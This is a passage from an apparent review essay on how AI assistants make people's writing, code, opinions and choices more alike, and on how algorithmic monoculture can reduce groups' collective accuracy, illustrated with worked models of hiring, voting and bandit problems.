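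Writers took about a third of their text from the model, whichever one they used, so the amount of help does not explain the difference. InstructGPT's suggestions were more alike, as one would expect if training on human feedback narrows the range of a model's output. The passages people wrote themselves were no less varied. In this experiment, the essays became more alike because people added similar suggestions, and there was no sign that the model had changed how they thought about the rest. But each session was short, and repeated use could have other effects.

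Many experiments have since compared people who create something with AI to people who work alone. De Rooij and Biskjaer (2026), in *Does generative AI make us think alike?*, pooled 61 effect sizes from 19 studies. Because one study often contributed several effect sizes, they used a three-level analysis to separate variation within studies from variation between them. *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026), a conference paper on the same analysis, reports that AI increased similarity by an average of *d* = 0.334, or a third of a standard deviation. If similarity scores follow a bell curve, a work made with AI would be more typical of its group than a work made without it about 59% of the time, compared with 50% if AI had no effect.

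*Generative AI and Creativity* (Holzner, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) had earlier reported a much larger loss of diversity, 0.86 standard deviations, which corresponds to about 73% on the same scale. It reviewed 28 studies, but only a few measured diversity. The later, smaller estimate is based on more evidence.

Neither average predicts the result of a given task. De Rooij and Biskjaer found the strongest convergence when people had to solve a defined problem. *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform* (Dolan, 2026) gives improving public transportation as an example. Convergence was weaker in very open tasks, such as thinking of uses for a paperclip. This may be because people rely more on the assistant's suggestions when they have a specific problem. The studies also date from 2022 to early 2026, so the average mixes several generations of models.

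In a few of the studies, people went on to a new task without AI, and their ideas still seemed more alike than those of people who had never used it. This would be a more serious effect than the one Padmakumar and He found, because it would mean assistants influence the ideas people come up with on their own. De Rooij and Biskjaer treat this finding as preliminary. They also suggest that a small effect may matter because so many people use AI. More users would mean that more texts are affected, but would not by themselves make any two texts more alike.

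### Writing toward another culture

Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, recruited 60 lifelong residents of India and 58 of the United States. Each person wrote four short texts in English: one each about a favorite food, public figure, and festival or holiday, and an email asking a boss for two weeks' leave. Sixty-five of them, chosen at random, saw suggestions from GPT-4o in gray as they typed and could accept them with one key.

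The model's most common suggestions included pizza as the writer's favorite food and Christmas as the favorite festival. Indian participants took 53% of their final text from suggestions, and Americans took 42%. With the suggestions, Indians wrote more like Americans. They mentioned Western foods more often, and when they wrote about Indian food and festivals, they tended to describe them as a Western observer might. The suggestions also made essays from the same country more alike. People have a good reason to accept the suggestions, since they saved Indians about 35% of their time and Americans about 30%.

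The model could make Indian suggestions once a writer had given it some Indian context. Its defaults therefore mattered most at the start of a text, before the writer had settled on a subject. An assistant that waited until the writer had finished the first sentence might have had a smaller effect, though the experiment did not test this.

Only 24 Indians wrote without AI, and most of the Indian participants had university degrees and did paid tasks on an international website. When asked about their favorite food in a paid 50-word exercise, people may also have named whichever food took the least effort to type. The experiment shows that suggestions changed what people wrote about themselves, but it doesn't show whether they changed anyone's tastes.

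### Code that looks more alike but works in different ways

One objection to much of this research is that similarity scores mainly measure style rather than thought. The objection has some merit. Lee and colleagues found that standard measures sometimes counted a rewritten equation as a new approach to a problem. The objection applies even to Padmakumar and He's comparison of key points, because their main measure was based on shared words. However, a second measure, based on meaning, gave the same result.

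Computer code is a good place to test the objection because a program's wording is easier to separate from its method. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture* (Burtch, 2026) examined 61,565 public submissions to 285 contests on Kaggle, a website where people compete to make the best predictions from the same data. The submissions date from 2019 to mid-2026.

Burtch began with a trivial choice. A random seed is a number that sets a program's random-number generator going, so that anyone who runs the program again gets the same result. Programmers have long liked to use 42, after a joke in Douglas Adams's novel *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*. Of the submissions that set a seed, about 42% used 42 when ChatGPT came out, and 91.9% did in May 2026. The share grew by 0.3 percentage points a month before the release and by about 1.2 points a month after it. (Burtch's text gives 0.92 for the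 later rate, but in the regression this figure is the increase in the rate.)

For the wider comparison, Burtch removed comments from the code, masked the seeds and measured how much submissions to the same contest differed. One measure compared short sequences of code to capture syntax. The other used an embedding model designed to find code that does a similar job. In a check on artificial programs, the first measure grouped programs with the same variable names, and the second grouped programs that used the same method.

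Burtch found that code submitted to Kaggle competitions grew more alike in syntax after ChatGPT's release, but found no significant change in approach. The same was true of people who had competed before the release, so an influx of beginners does not explain the convergence. Variable names and routine steps, such as loading data and drawing plots, converged most. The parts that call machine-learning algorithms, where contestants choose their method, did not converge.

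The evidence that approaches stayed varied is weaker than the evidence that syntax converged. Relative to the earlier trend, the average distance between approaches fell by 0.0007 a month, with a 95% confidence interval from a fall of 0.0021 to a rise of 0.0006. The fall for syntax was 0.0017 a month, which is within that interval, so the distance between approaches could have fallen just as much. Contests with more AI-written comments also had slightly more similar approaches, although the effect was about half as large as the one for syntax. Burtch's other measure, which estimates the number of independent ways in which a contest's submissions differ, is better evidence that approaches stayed varied. It fell clearly for syntax and showed no sign of falling for approach.

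Burtch explains this by suggesting that people specify some choices and leave others to the assistant. A Kaggle contestant may tell an assistant which algorithm to use without mentioning the seed or how to load the data, and the assistant uses its defaults for those. Kaggle also rewards contestants for finding something that others have missed. A programmer who only wants a bug fixed might let the assistant choose the method too, and then approaches could also converge.

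### Essays with more varied words and more similar ideas

College admissions essays changed in the opposite way. In *The Creative Link Between Words and Ideas is Weakening*, Moon, Kushlev and colleagues compared personal statements by 372,793 applicants from before and after ChatGPT's release. The later essays used a greater variety of words, but their ideas varied less, both from sentence to sentence and from essay to essay. Raters still judged the later essays to be more creative, apparently because of the richer vocabulary.

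The before-and-after comparison has the same weakness as the trends on Reddit, since other things changed around the same time. In June 2023, for example, the US Supreme Court ruled against race-conscious admissions, which may have altered what applicants wrote about. This matters because the changes were strongest among minority applicants. But Moon and colleagues also ran three controlled experiments, in which using AI made the words more varied and the ideas more similar.

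These results make it hard to argue that AI only standardizes style. If the measure of ideas had just been picking up vocabulary, it would have moved with vocabulary. The objection is still a good reason not to treat a general similarity score as a measure of thought, because such a score could have missed the convergence in the essays and exaggerated it in the code. Burtch's distinction may explain why the essays and the code differed, since a Kaggle contestant usually starts with a method in mind, while an applicant may well ask an assistant what to write about.

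### Which kind of convergence matters for knowledge

In *The homogenizing effect of large language models on human expression and thought*, a review in Trends in Cognitive Sciences, Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2026) warn of a loss of variety in language, perspective and reasoning. Their evidence about language includes texts that people wrote and models then edited. Much of their evidence about perspective concerns the opinions that models express, which users may not adopt. On reasoning, they suggest that the step-by-step style of many models may discourage people from solving problems more intuitively, but this is a conjecture.

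When people's writing styles become more alike, readers mainly lose information about the writer. According to the review, people at risk of Alzheimer's disease may repeat themselves or leave out small grammatical words, and an assistant that tidied their writing would hide these early signs. The same tidying can protect people who face prejudice because of their dialect, and the review accepts that some standardization makes communication easier. In either case, readers lose little information about the subject, so someone who reads ten polished abstracts can still learn ten different results.

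If most essays on a question make the same points, someone who reads all of them will find fewer arguments to weigh against each other. Readers can also lose detail when writers converge on the same cultural references. If a writer in India names pizza instead of a regional dish, or describes the regional dish as any outsider could, readers miss details that only someone familiar with it would know.

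Even a shared convention can lead many people to the same mistake. Programmers often use a random seed to decide which part of their data to set aside for testing. If contestants split the same data with the same function and seed, they all test on the same portion, and a method that happens to suit that portion will look better than it is to all of them. Burtch did not test this mechanism but found a pattern that would fit it. Kaggle shows contestants their scores on one part of the test data during a contest, then ranks them on a hidden part at the end. Scores dropped more from the first part to the second in contests where submissions were more alike. But this compares different contests, and some kinds of problem may lead both to similar submissions and to larger drops.

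## What assistants do to the variety of opinions and choices

An assistant can change people's opinions without making them more alike. Suppose four people rate a policy 1, 2, 3 and 4 on a five-point scale. If talking to an assistant raises each rating by one point, opinion shifts and the average rises from 2.5 to 3.5, but the four people disagree as much as before. If the ratings instead become 1.75, 2.25, 2.75 and 3.25, the average stays at 2.5 and the disagreement halves. This fall in the spread of opinions is called homogenization. The standard deviation measures the spread as a typical distance from the average.

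Most experiments on how assistants affect opinions measure shifts, yet people often cite them as evidence of homogenization. Grimmett's *AI may be making us think and write more alike*, which reports on the review by Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani, supports the claim that chatbots standardize thought partly with studies in which people's opinions moved toward those of a biased model. Such studies are relevant because people who all move toward one view often end up closer together, though how much closer depends on how the influence works.

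### A simple model of influence

The simplest model treats a person's new opinion as a weighted average of the old one and the assistant's:

new opinion = (1 − *w*) × old opinion + *w* × assistant's view

The weight *w* is 0 if the person ignores the assistant and 1 if they adopt its view completely. If *w* is 0.2 and the assistant's view is 4, someone at 1 moves to 1.6 and someone at 5 moves to 4.8, so the gap between them shrinks from 4 points to 3.2. If the assistant's view is 2, they move to 1.2 and 4.4, and the gap is again 3.2. The assistant's view has no effect on the gap because it cancels out when we subtract one opinion from the other.

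Every difference between two people therefore shrinks by a fifth, and so does the standard deviation. The variance is the square of the standard deviation, so it falls by 36% (0.8² = 0.64). The assistant's view only determines where people converge. Even a moderate view would make opinions more alike if everyone heard it. The average might not move, in which case an experiment that measured only the average would miss the effect.

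These results assume that everyone gives the assistant the same weight. If instead half the population moves 40% of the way toward the assistant's view and the other half ignores it, the average still moves a fifth of the way, but the variance falls by at most 32%. If the assistant's view is three standard deviations from the average, the variance rises by 4%, because the people it influences move away from the rest.

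Choices between two options can also become more varied. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, an experiment from 2024, people judged whether a set of faces looked more sad or more happy, then saw an algorithm's answer. They changed their own answer about 33% of the time when the algorithm disagreed and 0.3% of the time when it agreed. Now imagine a town where 20% of people support a proposal, and an assistant that favors it persuades a third of the rest. Support rises to 47%, and the effective number of opinions rises from 1.5 to 2. The assistant has pushed everyone in one direction and left the town more evenly divided. (Judgments about faces are a poor guide to politics, so the third is only an illustration.)

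### Assistants that adapt to the user

Many assistants know something about the user, and some tend to agree with whatever the user seems to think. The averaging model then gives quite different results. With *w* at 0.2, one conversation would have these effects:

| What the assistant tells each person | Effect on the spread of opinions |
|---|---|
| The same view as everyone else | Falls by 20% |
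| A view halfway between the person's own and a common one | Falls by 10% |
| The person's own view | No change |
| The person's own view, but half as far again from the average | Rises by 10% |
| The typical view of the person's political camp | Falls by 20% within each camp, while the gap between camps stays the same |

In the last case, the overall standard deviation can understate how much variety is lost. For example, two camps of equal size might have average opinions of 2 and 4, with a standard deviation of 0.5 within each. After five conversations, the standard deviation within each camp has fallen by two thirds, to 0.16. Across the whole population it has fallen by only 9%, from 1.12 to 1.01, because most of the disagreement was between the camps.

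Repeated averaging would eventually remove all disagreement between people who keep hearing the same view. In practice, people have experiences and friends that pull them back toward their own opinions. Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen (2026), in *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use*, include such a pull in a model of writing style. Each author has a preferred style *r*ᵢ and gives weight *λ* to the style *q* of a shared model. In the long run the author's style settles at

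*p*ᵢ = (1 − *λ*)*r*ᵢ + *λq*

If *λ* is 0.5, the difference between any two authors is half the difference between their preferred styles. It doesn't shrink further, however long they use the model.

In the personalized version, each author's model learns partly from that author's writing, with weight *ρ*, and partly from everyone's. Its style settles at *q*ᵢ = *ρp*ᵢ + (1 − *ρ*)*P*, where *P* is the average style of the population. Putting this in place of *q* shows that the share of the original differences that remains is

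(1 − *λ*) / (1 − *ρλ*)

With *λ* still at 0.5, a *ρ* of two thirds preserves 75% of the differences, compared with 50% for a shared model. A *ρ* of 1 preserves all of them, because each author's model then learns only from that author. If all authors give a shared model the same weight, retraining it on their writing changes the style they converge on but leaves them just as close together.

The same algebra could describe opinions, but Thejaswi and colleagues apply it only to style and test it only in simulations. In this algebra, when all authors give their models the same weight, every difference between authors shrinks by the same proportion, so personalization preserves existing camps and creates no new ones.

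In another simulation, this one of opinions, Grisold and Schneider (2026) ran 50,000 group discussions of controversial statements, with language models playing all the people (*GenAI as an 'Invisible Hand' in Opinion Dynamics*). In mixed groups, an assistant instructed to disagree changed the average rating by 0.12 points on a five-point scale. When it also had a profile of each person, the change was 0.21 points. A neutral assistant changed the average more in groups of similar people (0.12) than in mixed groups (0.07). Grisold and Schneider attribute this to the assistant drawing like-minded groups back from extreme positions. But these figures are absolute changes in the average, so by themselves they don't show the direction of the change or its effect on how much opinions varied. Simulated people may also respond to arguments differently from real ones.

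An assistant can also affect which opinions people encounter without changing their minds. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Reduce Opinion-Based Network Segregation* (Huq, Claggett and Shirado, 2025), 711 people discussed political topics in small groups and could switch groups between rounds. Some saw AI-suggested messages that firmly defended their own stance, while others saw suggestions that also acknowledged what the rest of the group thought. Only 6.4% of participants changed their stance during the session. But compared with discussions without AI, the average opinions of different groups moved apart faster when suggestions defended each person's stance, and people sorted themselves by opinion less when suggestions acknowledged others. Telling people to look for common ground did not reduce this sorting.

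### Writing assistants that take a side

The best-known evidence that assistants influence opinions comes from experiments in which researchers gave a writing tool a point of view. *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post about whether social media is good for society. A third wrote alone, and the rest saw suggestions from GPT-3. The researchers secretly instructed GPT-3 to argue to half of this second group that social media is good, and to the other half that it is bad.

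In a survey afterwards, 45% of those who had used the favorable model called social media good for society, compared with 35% of those who wrote alone. The favorable model shifted opinions by 0.22 standard deviations, and the critical one by 0.19 in the other direction. Participants wrote 63% of their sentences without help, so they were not simply accepting every suggestion. The effect on the posts was largest among people who finished quickly, but those who took four to six minutes also wrote posts that leaned in the direction of the model's suggestions.

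Few participants noticed the slant. Only 10% of those who agreed with it thought the suggestions were unbalanced, compared with 30% of those who disagreed.

The two models in this experiment moved their users' opinions in opposite directions, and the shifts add up to a gap of about 0.41 standard deviations. If half of a population used each model and opinions within each half stayed as varied as before, the overall variance would rise by about 4%. Opinions would become more alike only if most people used assistants that lean the same way.

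Williams-Ceci and colleagues, including several of the same researchers, published two more experiments in *Science Advances* in March 2026. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes both. In the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardized testing in schools. Some wrote alone, and some saw suggestions from GPT-3.5 that favored testing. A third group read a list of the model's arguments before writing, to check whether the arguments alone would change their minds.

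People who saw the suggestions as they wrote ended up nearly half a point closer to the model's position on a five-point scale than those who wrote alone. The list had a weaker effect. About 30% of those who saw suggestions accepted none, but their opinions shifted too. *Reactive Writers* (2026) offers a possible reason. It found that writers with an AI assistant spend less effort recalling their own ideas and more on judging and developing the ones it offers. A suggestion could then influence a writer who rejects its wording.

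In the second experiment, 1,097 people gave their opinions weeks before writing about the death penalty, voting rights for people convicted of felonies, genetically modified organisms or fracking. Some received suggestions from GPT-4 that leaned liberal or conservative depending on the topic. Their opinions again moved toward the model's position, while those of people who wrote alone did not. The researchers warned some participants about the bias beforehand and told others afterwards, but neither step reduced the shift. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, about three quarters of the people who received suggestions called them "reasonable and balanced".

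Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, told Science News that AI can homogenize people's thoughts as well as their words. But both news accounts of the experiments give only average shifts, which don't show whether opinions became more alike. Suppose that people who wrote alone had an average opinion of 3 and the model argued for 5. If each person's opinion moved a quarter of the way toward 5 (*w* = 0.25), the average would rise by half a point and the spread of opinions would fall by a quarter. If everyone instead moved up by half a point, the average would rise just as much, but the spread would stay the same. The second experiment recorded people's opinions before and after they wrote, so its data could help settle the question.

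A shift in opinions can matter even if they don't converge. Naaman points out that about 20,000 votes in Pennsylvania could decide an election. But the experiments show only what a biased writing tool can do in one session. They did not test how long the effect lasts or what happens when an assistant isn't told to take a side.

### Assistants that are not told to take a side

Very few studies measure the spread of opinions after people use an ordinary assistant. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) reports the largest relevant experiment. About 1,500 Americans each made ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how much to invest, how much of $3 to share with a stranger, or how strongly to support a public policy. They first said which way they were leaning. For some decisions, they then chatted for a few minutes with GPT-5.2 or GPT-4o, both instructed to behave like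 a typical consumer assistant.

Most of the considerations the assistants raised (62%) supported the way the person was already leaning. Even so, the chats shrank the gap between people with opposite leanings by 0.22 standard deviations. Of the 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82% had expected the chats to widen it. When Conlon and Schwardmann told the assistant to make people feel confident in their leaning, the gap did not differ significantly from the gap without a chat. The averaging model predicts roughly this result for an assistant that repeats each person's own view.

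This is the best evidence so far that ordinary assistants bring decisions closer together. But it measures the gap between two group averages, and the total spread also depends on how much people vary within each group. Suppose the groups are the same size and their averages start one standard deviation apart. If the variation within each group stays the same, narrowing the gap by 0.22 standard deviations reduces the overall standard deviation by about 5%. If people within each group become more varied, the overall standard deviation might not fall at all.

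Some of the convergence was an improvement, since the chats made people 0.12 standard deviations more accurate on tasks with a correct answer, such as working out a tax bill. But the gap shrank about as much on tasks that depend on personal preference and have no correct answer.

Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, measured shift and convergence separately. They asked 200 Americans to advise people facing real dilemmas and to fill in a questionnaire about their own values. Some first discussed the dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, instructed to help them think without recommending anything. The others read a fixed, AI-written list of considerations. Compared with the list, the conversations shifted people's priorities toward their own interests and away from their ties to others by 0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations. All three assistants moved people in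 nearly the same direction. By the next task, which people did without AI, the shift had almost disappeared.

Yet the researchers found no convergence in the direction of people's values or in the advice they wrote. Each person's advice contained words and ideas from their own conversation, and the conversations differed. However, the people who read the list all received the same AI-written ideas, so any convergence among them would hide convergence among those who chatted. With only 200 people in four conditions, the study could also have missed a moderate fall in spread.

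Smaller studies give mixed results:

- For *An Experimental Method to Study Opinion Diffusion in Human-AI Hybrid Societies* (2026), researchers passed opinions through networks of people, of AI agents and of both. Opinions ended up most varied in the network of people, and negative ones disappeared from the mixed network. But the researchers ran each of these two networks only once, so the difference may be chance.
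- In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026), 31% of people changed their opinion after talking to a balanced chatbot, compared with 59% after talking to one that always disagreed. The number of people who changed their minds does not show whether they ended up closer together.
- In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), people decided how much of a possible £97 prize to give to a malaria charity. Neither ChatGPT-5.5 nor a human adviser changed how they behaved. Even an unchanged average donation could conceal convergence, if generous people gave less and others gave more.

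None of these studies follows the same people through months of ordinary use. The effect could build up over repeated conversations, or each conversation's effect could fade before the next, as in the study of values.

### Choices that people hand over to an AI agent

When people let an AI agent choose for them, its choice replaces theirs, which corresponds to a *w* of 1. An agent without information about them has no basis for choosing differently for different people. Matz and colleagues followed their study of Facebook pages with an experiment on new choices. They asked 348 people to pick 10 to 15 items from each of three catalogs, which contained 150 movies, 150 books and 150 podcasts. GPT-5-mini then picked the same number of items for each person, once with no information about them and once with a 20-line summary of their past messages to ChatGPT.

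The researchers compared the agents' picks with people's own. They scored distinctiveness by how unpopular the items were, and breadth by how evenly the items covered different categories and how much their content varied. The differences, in standard deviations, were:

| | Distinctiveness | Breadth of categories | Variety of content |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent without information** | −2.20 | +0.29 | +0.29 |
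| **Personalized agent** | +0.74 | No clear change | −0.18 |

The agent without information chose much more popular items than people did, but covered a wider range. The personalized agent chose less popular items with less varied content than people did. In the Facebook study, personalization also kept people more distinct while narrowing the range of topics each person chose.

The distinctiveness score measures popularity rather than how much people's choices overlap. If an agent recommended the same obscure documentary to everyone, its picks would still count as distinctive. Counting how many items different people's lists share would test convergence more directly.

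Personalized agents also mostly failed to reflect how unusual each person's taste was. People who picked obscure items for themselves were generally no more likely to receive obscure items from their agent. Agents that saw which movies, books or podcasts a person had already picked reflected taste better, especially when they chose the whole list at once. But seeing those earlier picks also made the agents' choices more popular and less varied than a general summary did. Choosing one item at a time had the same drawback.

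These effects appeared when the agent made the choice. Matz and colleagues also had people choose for themselves. ChatGPT sorted the catalog for some of them, with or without personalization, and others saw it in random order. The order made almost no difference to how distinctive or varied their choices were. But everyone could see all 150 items, and an assistant that mentions only three movies might influence choices more.

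## Algorithmic monoculture and its cost to collective knowledge

If people's writing, opinions and choices grow more alike, the most serious harm may be that people become worse at finding things out together. Most research on this harm concerns algorithmic monoculture, in which many people or institutions rely on the same algorithm, or on algorithms that make similar errors. In a polyculture, they rely on different algorithms whose errors are at least partly independent. The terms come from farming, where one disease can destroy every field of the same crop.

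Kleinberg and Raghavan showed in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021) that a shared algorithm can do harm even when it is more accurate than the judgments it replaces. This harm can occur in ordinary conditions, whereas the comparison with farming suggests that a shared algorithm does harm only when something unexpected happens.

### A model of hiring

In the model, two firms each want to hire one person from the same pool. Each candidate has a true value that is the same for both firms, but neither firm can observe it. Each firm chooses between two imperfect rankings. One comes from its own human evaluator, whose errors are independent of those made by the other firm's evaluator. The other comes from an algorithm that makes fewer errors but gives both firms the same list. The firms hire in random order, each taking the highest candidate still available on its chosen ranking.

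Suppose that three candidates are worth 200, 100 and 0. In the Mallows model, one of the standard ways to describe imperfect rankings, each pair of candidates in the wrong order makes a ranking less likely by a fixed factor. If the factor is 0.5 for the evaluators and 0.46 for the algorithm, an evaluator puts the best candidate first 57% of the time and the algorithm does so 60% of the time. The average value of a firm's hire is then:

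| | Other firm uses its evaluator | Other firm uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm uses its evaluator** | 124.1 | 122.9 |
| **Firm uses the algorithm** | 127.7 | 123.6 |

A firm gains by switching to the algorithm, whatever the other firm does. But once both have switched, each firm's hire is worth 123.6 on average instead of 124.1. The firm that hires first benefits from the algorithm's accuracy, and its hire is worth 147 instead of 143. The firm that hires second loses more than the first gains, and its hire is worth 100 instead of 105, because it has to take the algorithm's second choice, whereas its own evaluator would have judged the remaining candidates afresh.

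Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that the same thing can happen whenever two conditions hold. First, when two independent rankings of equal accuracy disagree about the best candidate, the first choice on either list must be better on average than the second. Second, a firm must do better when the firm ahead of it uses a less accurate ranking. The Mallows model always meets both conditions. Another standard model, Plackett–Luce, never meets the first, and under it a shared ranking affects the outcome only through its accuracy.

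The losses in their examples are small. In one with two firms, the total value of the hires falls by about 4%, and in another with three firms, each firm's average falls from 0.552 to 0.551. Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026) show in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* that firms choosing their rankings freely get at least half the value that the best possible combination of rankings would give. They assume that no candidate has a negative value and that rankings are more likely to put two candidates in the right order than the wrong one. This limit still allows a large loss, but a much more accurate algorithm would leave both firms better off.

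### Eleven people with one adviser

The loss can be much larger when people pool their conclusions. Suppose eleven people face a yes-or-no question and each follows a different adviser who is right 70% of the time. If the advisers' errors are independent, a majority of the group will have the right answer about 92% of the time. If all eleven instead follow one adviser who is right 80% of the time, they are right or wrong together. Each person does better than before, but the majority is now wrong 20% of the time instead of about 8%.

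As in the hiring model, nobody has a reason not to switch to the better adviser. The first person to switch even makes the majority more accurate, because the better adviser's errors are still independent of everyone else's. The harm comes when most of the group has switched. The shared adviser would then have to be right 92% of the time to make up for the lost independence. The figure is higher for a larger group because, by the Condorcet jury theorem, a majority's accuracy approaches 100% as the group grows, provided that each member is more likely to be right than wrong and their errors are independent.

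Independent advisers help the group only if someone combines the answers, through a vote, a discussion or a review of the evidence. If each of the eleven people acts without consulting the others, the shared adviser is better.

### Whether monoculture shuts people out

A shared algorithm could also reject the same people everywhere. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani et al., 2022) calls this outcome homogenization. According to *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026), Bommasani and colleagues introduced a way to measure how much separate systems exclude the same individuals, and their results support the idea that systems built from shared components do so more.

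Using different algorithms may not solve the problem. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, had 20 language models rate how well résumés matched job descriptions. They then simulated firms that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, 0.3% of applicants would get no interview anywhere. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. If all the firms shared a single model, 75% would get none.

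In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) reply that interviews matter mainly because they lead to jobs, and monoculture doesn't reduce the number of jobs. (Raghavan also co-wrote the hiring model.) If 90 firms each hire one of 100 candidates, ten people remain without a job whether or not the firms use the same algorithm. A candidate the first firm rejects may be the next firm's top choice, because the first firm's hire has left the pool.

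Hedden and Raghavan conclude that whether monoculture is more likely than polyculture to shut out a whole social group depends on what one assumes about the algorithms. If every available algorithm puts some group last, monoculture is certain to exclude a group, while polyculture might not, because 90 algorithms are unlikely to share the same bias. If no algorithm is that biased, monoculture could not exclude a group, but polyculture still could, because people can miss out without being at the bottom of any list. For example, a candidate whom every firm ranks second gets no job if each firm has a different favorite.

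This defense works because the number of jobs is fixed and nobody can hold two. Any number of people can use the same answer, so if a shared assistant always gives Euclid's proof, every student can adopt it and none has to move on to the next proof on the list. Hedden and Raghavan accept that monoculture would exclude more people in a case like film awards, where every jury could honor the same actor. They expect competition to reduce the effect, because viewers would lose interest in a ceremony that repeated an earlier one. People who publish AI-written content have a similar reason to differ from their rivals. But a student who needs a proof, or a patient who wants to know what a symptom means, gains nothing from an answer that differs from everyone else's.

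### Combining many algorithms into one

Hedden and Raghavan take objections about information more seriously, including the one the eleven advisers illustrate. Their main reply is that a monoculture can use an ensemble, a single algorithm that combines many others. An ensemble can always match a polyculture by computing what the separate algorithms would have done together, and it can often do better.

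They tested this in simulations with 1,000 candidates. In the ordinary monoculture, all firms shared one imperfect estimate of each candidate's value. In the polyculture, each firm had its own estimate. In the ensemble, all firms used the average of those separate estimates. Firms hired the best candidates in the ensemble, with the polyculture close behind and the ordinary monoculture last. The ensemble did best because each decision used all the estimates, while a firm in the polyculture used only its own.

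Building the ensemble, though, may require collecting the same information as all the separate algorithms, and Hedden and Raghavan doubt that this is always practical. It is easy with language models, since a program can send one question to many of them, but their combined answer may be less accurate than the best model's. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of its questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, so the vote missed an available correct answer on about 14% of them. The comparison with the best model is a little unfair to the vote, because one can't know which model is best without checking the answers. Still, a vote among independent models of similar quality would have done far better.

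An ensemble of this kind also returns only one answer, which is a drawback when several are valid. If eleven models each independently give Euclid's proof 60% of the time and Euler's 40% of the time, Euclid's proof wins the vote about 75% of the time. Voting makes less common valid answers rarer in the same way that it reduces random errors.

### How a group can settle on the worse option

Perhaps the most compelling objection to monoculture, according to Hedden and Raghavan, is that it can stop people from trying alternatives. They study this with a two-armed bandit problem, in which a player faces two slot machines with unknown chances of winning and learns about each only by playing it.

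Suppose the machines are two treatments, A and B, which cure 60% and 50% of patients. Nobody knows these rates, but everyone starts with the same few results for each treatment. Patients then arrive one at a time, and each takes the treatment with the better record so far. In the monoculture, each patient sees all earlier results. In the polyculture, patients belong to *k* separate groups and see only their own group's results. After many patients, an observer pools all the results and judges which treatment is better.

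If treatment A has an unlucky start, patients stop choosing it, and its poor record never improves. Hedden and Raghavan show that every group eventually settles on one treatment for good. Let *w* be the probability, given the starting results, that a group settles on the worse one. A monoculture is a single group, so the observer ends up wrong with probability *w*. With several groups, there are three possibilities:

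- If every group settles on A, the observer correctly judges A to be better.
- If some groups settle on A and others on B, the observer eventually has plenty of data on both and again judges correctly.
- If every group settles on B, the observer may be wrong. Since the groups learn separately, the probability of this is *w*ᵏ.

Unless *w* is 0 or 1, *w*ᵏ is smaller than *w*. If *w* is 20% and there are five groups, *w*ᵏ is 0.03%. The theorem therefore implies that, over a long enough period, a monoculture is more likely than a polyculture to misidentify the better option.

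On average, a fifth of patients end up with the worse treatment in the polyculture, the same as in the monoculture, because each group still has a 20% chance of settling on it. The separate groups produce better evidence, but this helps patients only if someone collects it and tells them.

Separate groups also can't overcome shared starting evidence that is misleading enough. If they all start with one failure for A and one success for B, A's success rate is zero and B's can never fall that low, so every group will always choose B, even if A is better. Language models from different developers may be in a similar position because they learn from much of the same text.

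In hiring, the limit of one job per person forces firms to explore. They can't all hire the candidate they think is best, so most have to try someone lower on the list. Even so, when Hedden and Raghavan simulated repeated hiring from 100 candidates over 200 rounds, polyculture did better than ordinary monoculture. An ensemble led to much better hires than either and left an outside observer about as well informed as polyculture did.

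No such limit forces people to try different answers, since a million people can adopt the same remedy. The bandit theorem assumes that anyone can choose any option, so it fits answers better than it fits hiring. But it applies only when people can see how well an answer worked and others can learn from the result, as with remedies, recipes and research methods, so it has little bearing on which physicist to choose for an essay.

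Exploration can also come from other sources. Hedden and Raghavan point out that search engines deliberately test lower-ranked results, and that a group may learn enough if its members have different tastes or some ignore the advice. An assistant that sometimes gives a rare answer would help in the same way, though less so the more strongly its training favors the most common answer.

### Scientists who learn too much from one another

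Philosophers of science studied a similar problem before AI assistants existed. Zollman (2007), in *The communication structure of epistemic communities*, simulated scientists who learn from their own experiments and from their colleagues' results. In some conditions, the community was more reliable when its members knew less about one another's results. When everyone hears of the same misleading result, they may all abandon the better theory at once, and then nobody produces the evidence that would correct the mistake. If the result reaches only some of them, the others keep testing that theory, but the community takes longer to agree.

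The history of stomach ulcers shows how this can happen. In 1954, a study of more than 1,000 patients found no bacteria living in the stomach, and most researchers gave up the idea that bacteria cause ulcers. This was reasonable, since the study was large and careful, but it had used a stain that shows the relevant bacterium poorly. Robin Warren and Barry Marshall revived the idea around 1980 and received the Nobel Prize for it in 2005.

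This doesn't mean that scientists should keep their results to themselves. Other philosophers of science have argued that reducing communication is poor advice, because only findings that hold across many versions of a model should guide practice. Lasting disagreement isn't the goal either, since a community that never settled on a theory would keep spending effort on the worse one.

*Navigating Epistemic Monocultures in AI-Driven Science* adds an AI adviser to this kind of model. Each of 100 simulated scientists has a research strategy made up of 20 yes-or-no decisions, and the value of each decision depends on several of the others. In each round, a scientist may copy a successful colleague, try changing one decision or ask the AI. The AI can advise on only 10 of the decisions, such as how to analyze data. In the basic version, it tells everyone to copy those 10 decisions from whichever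 scientist is doing best.

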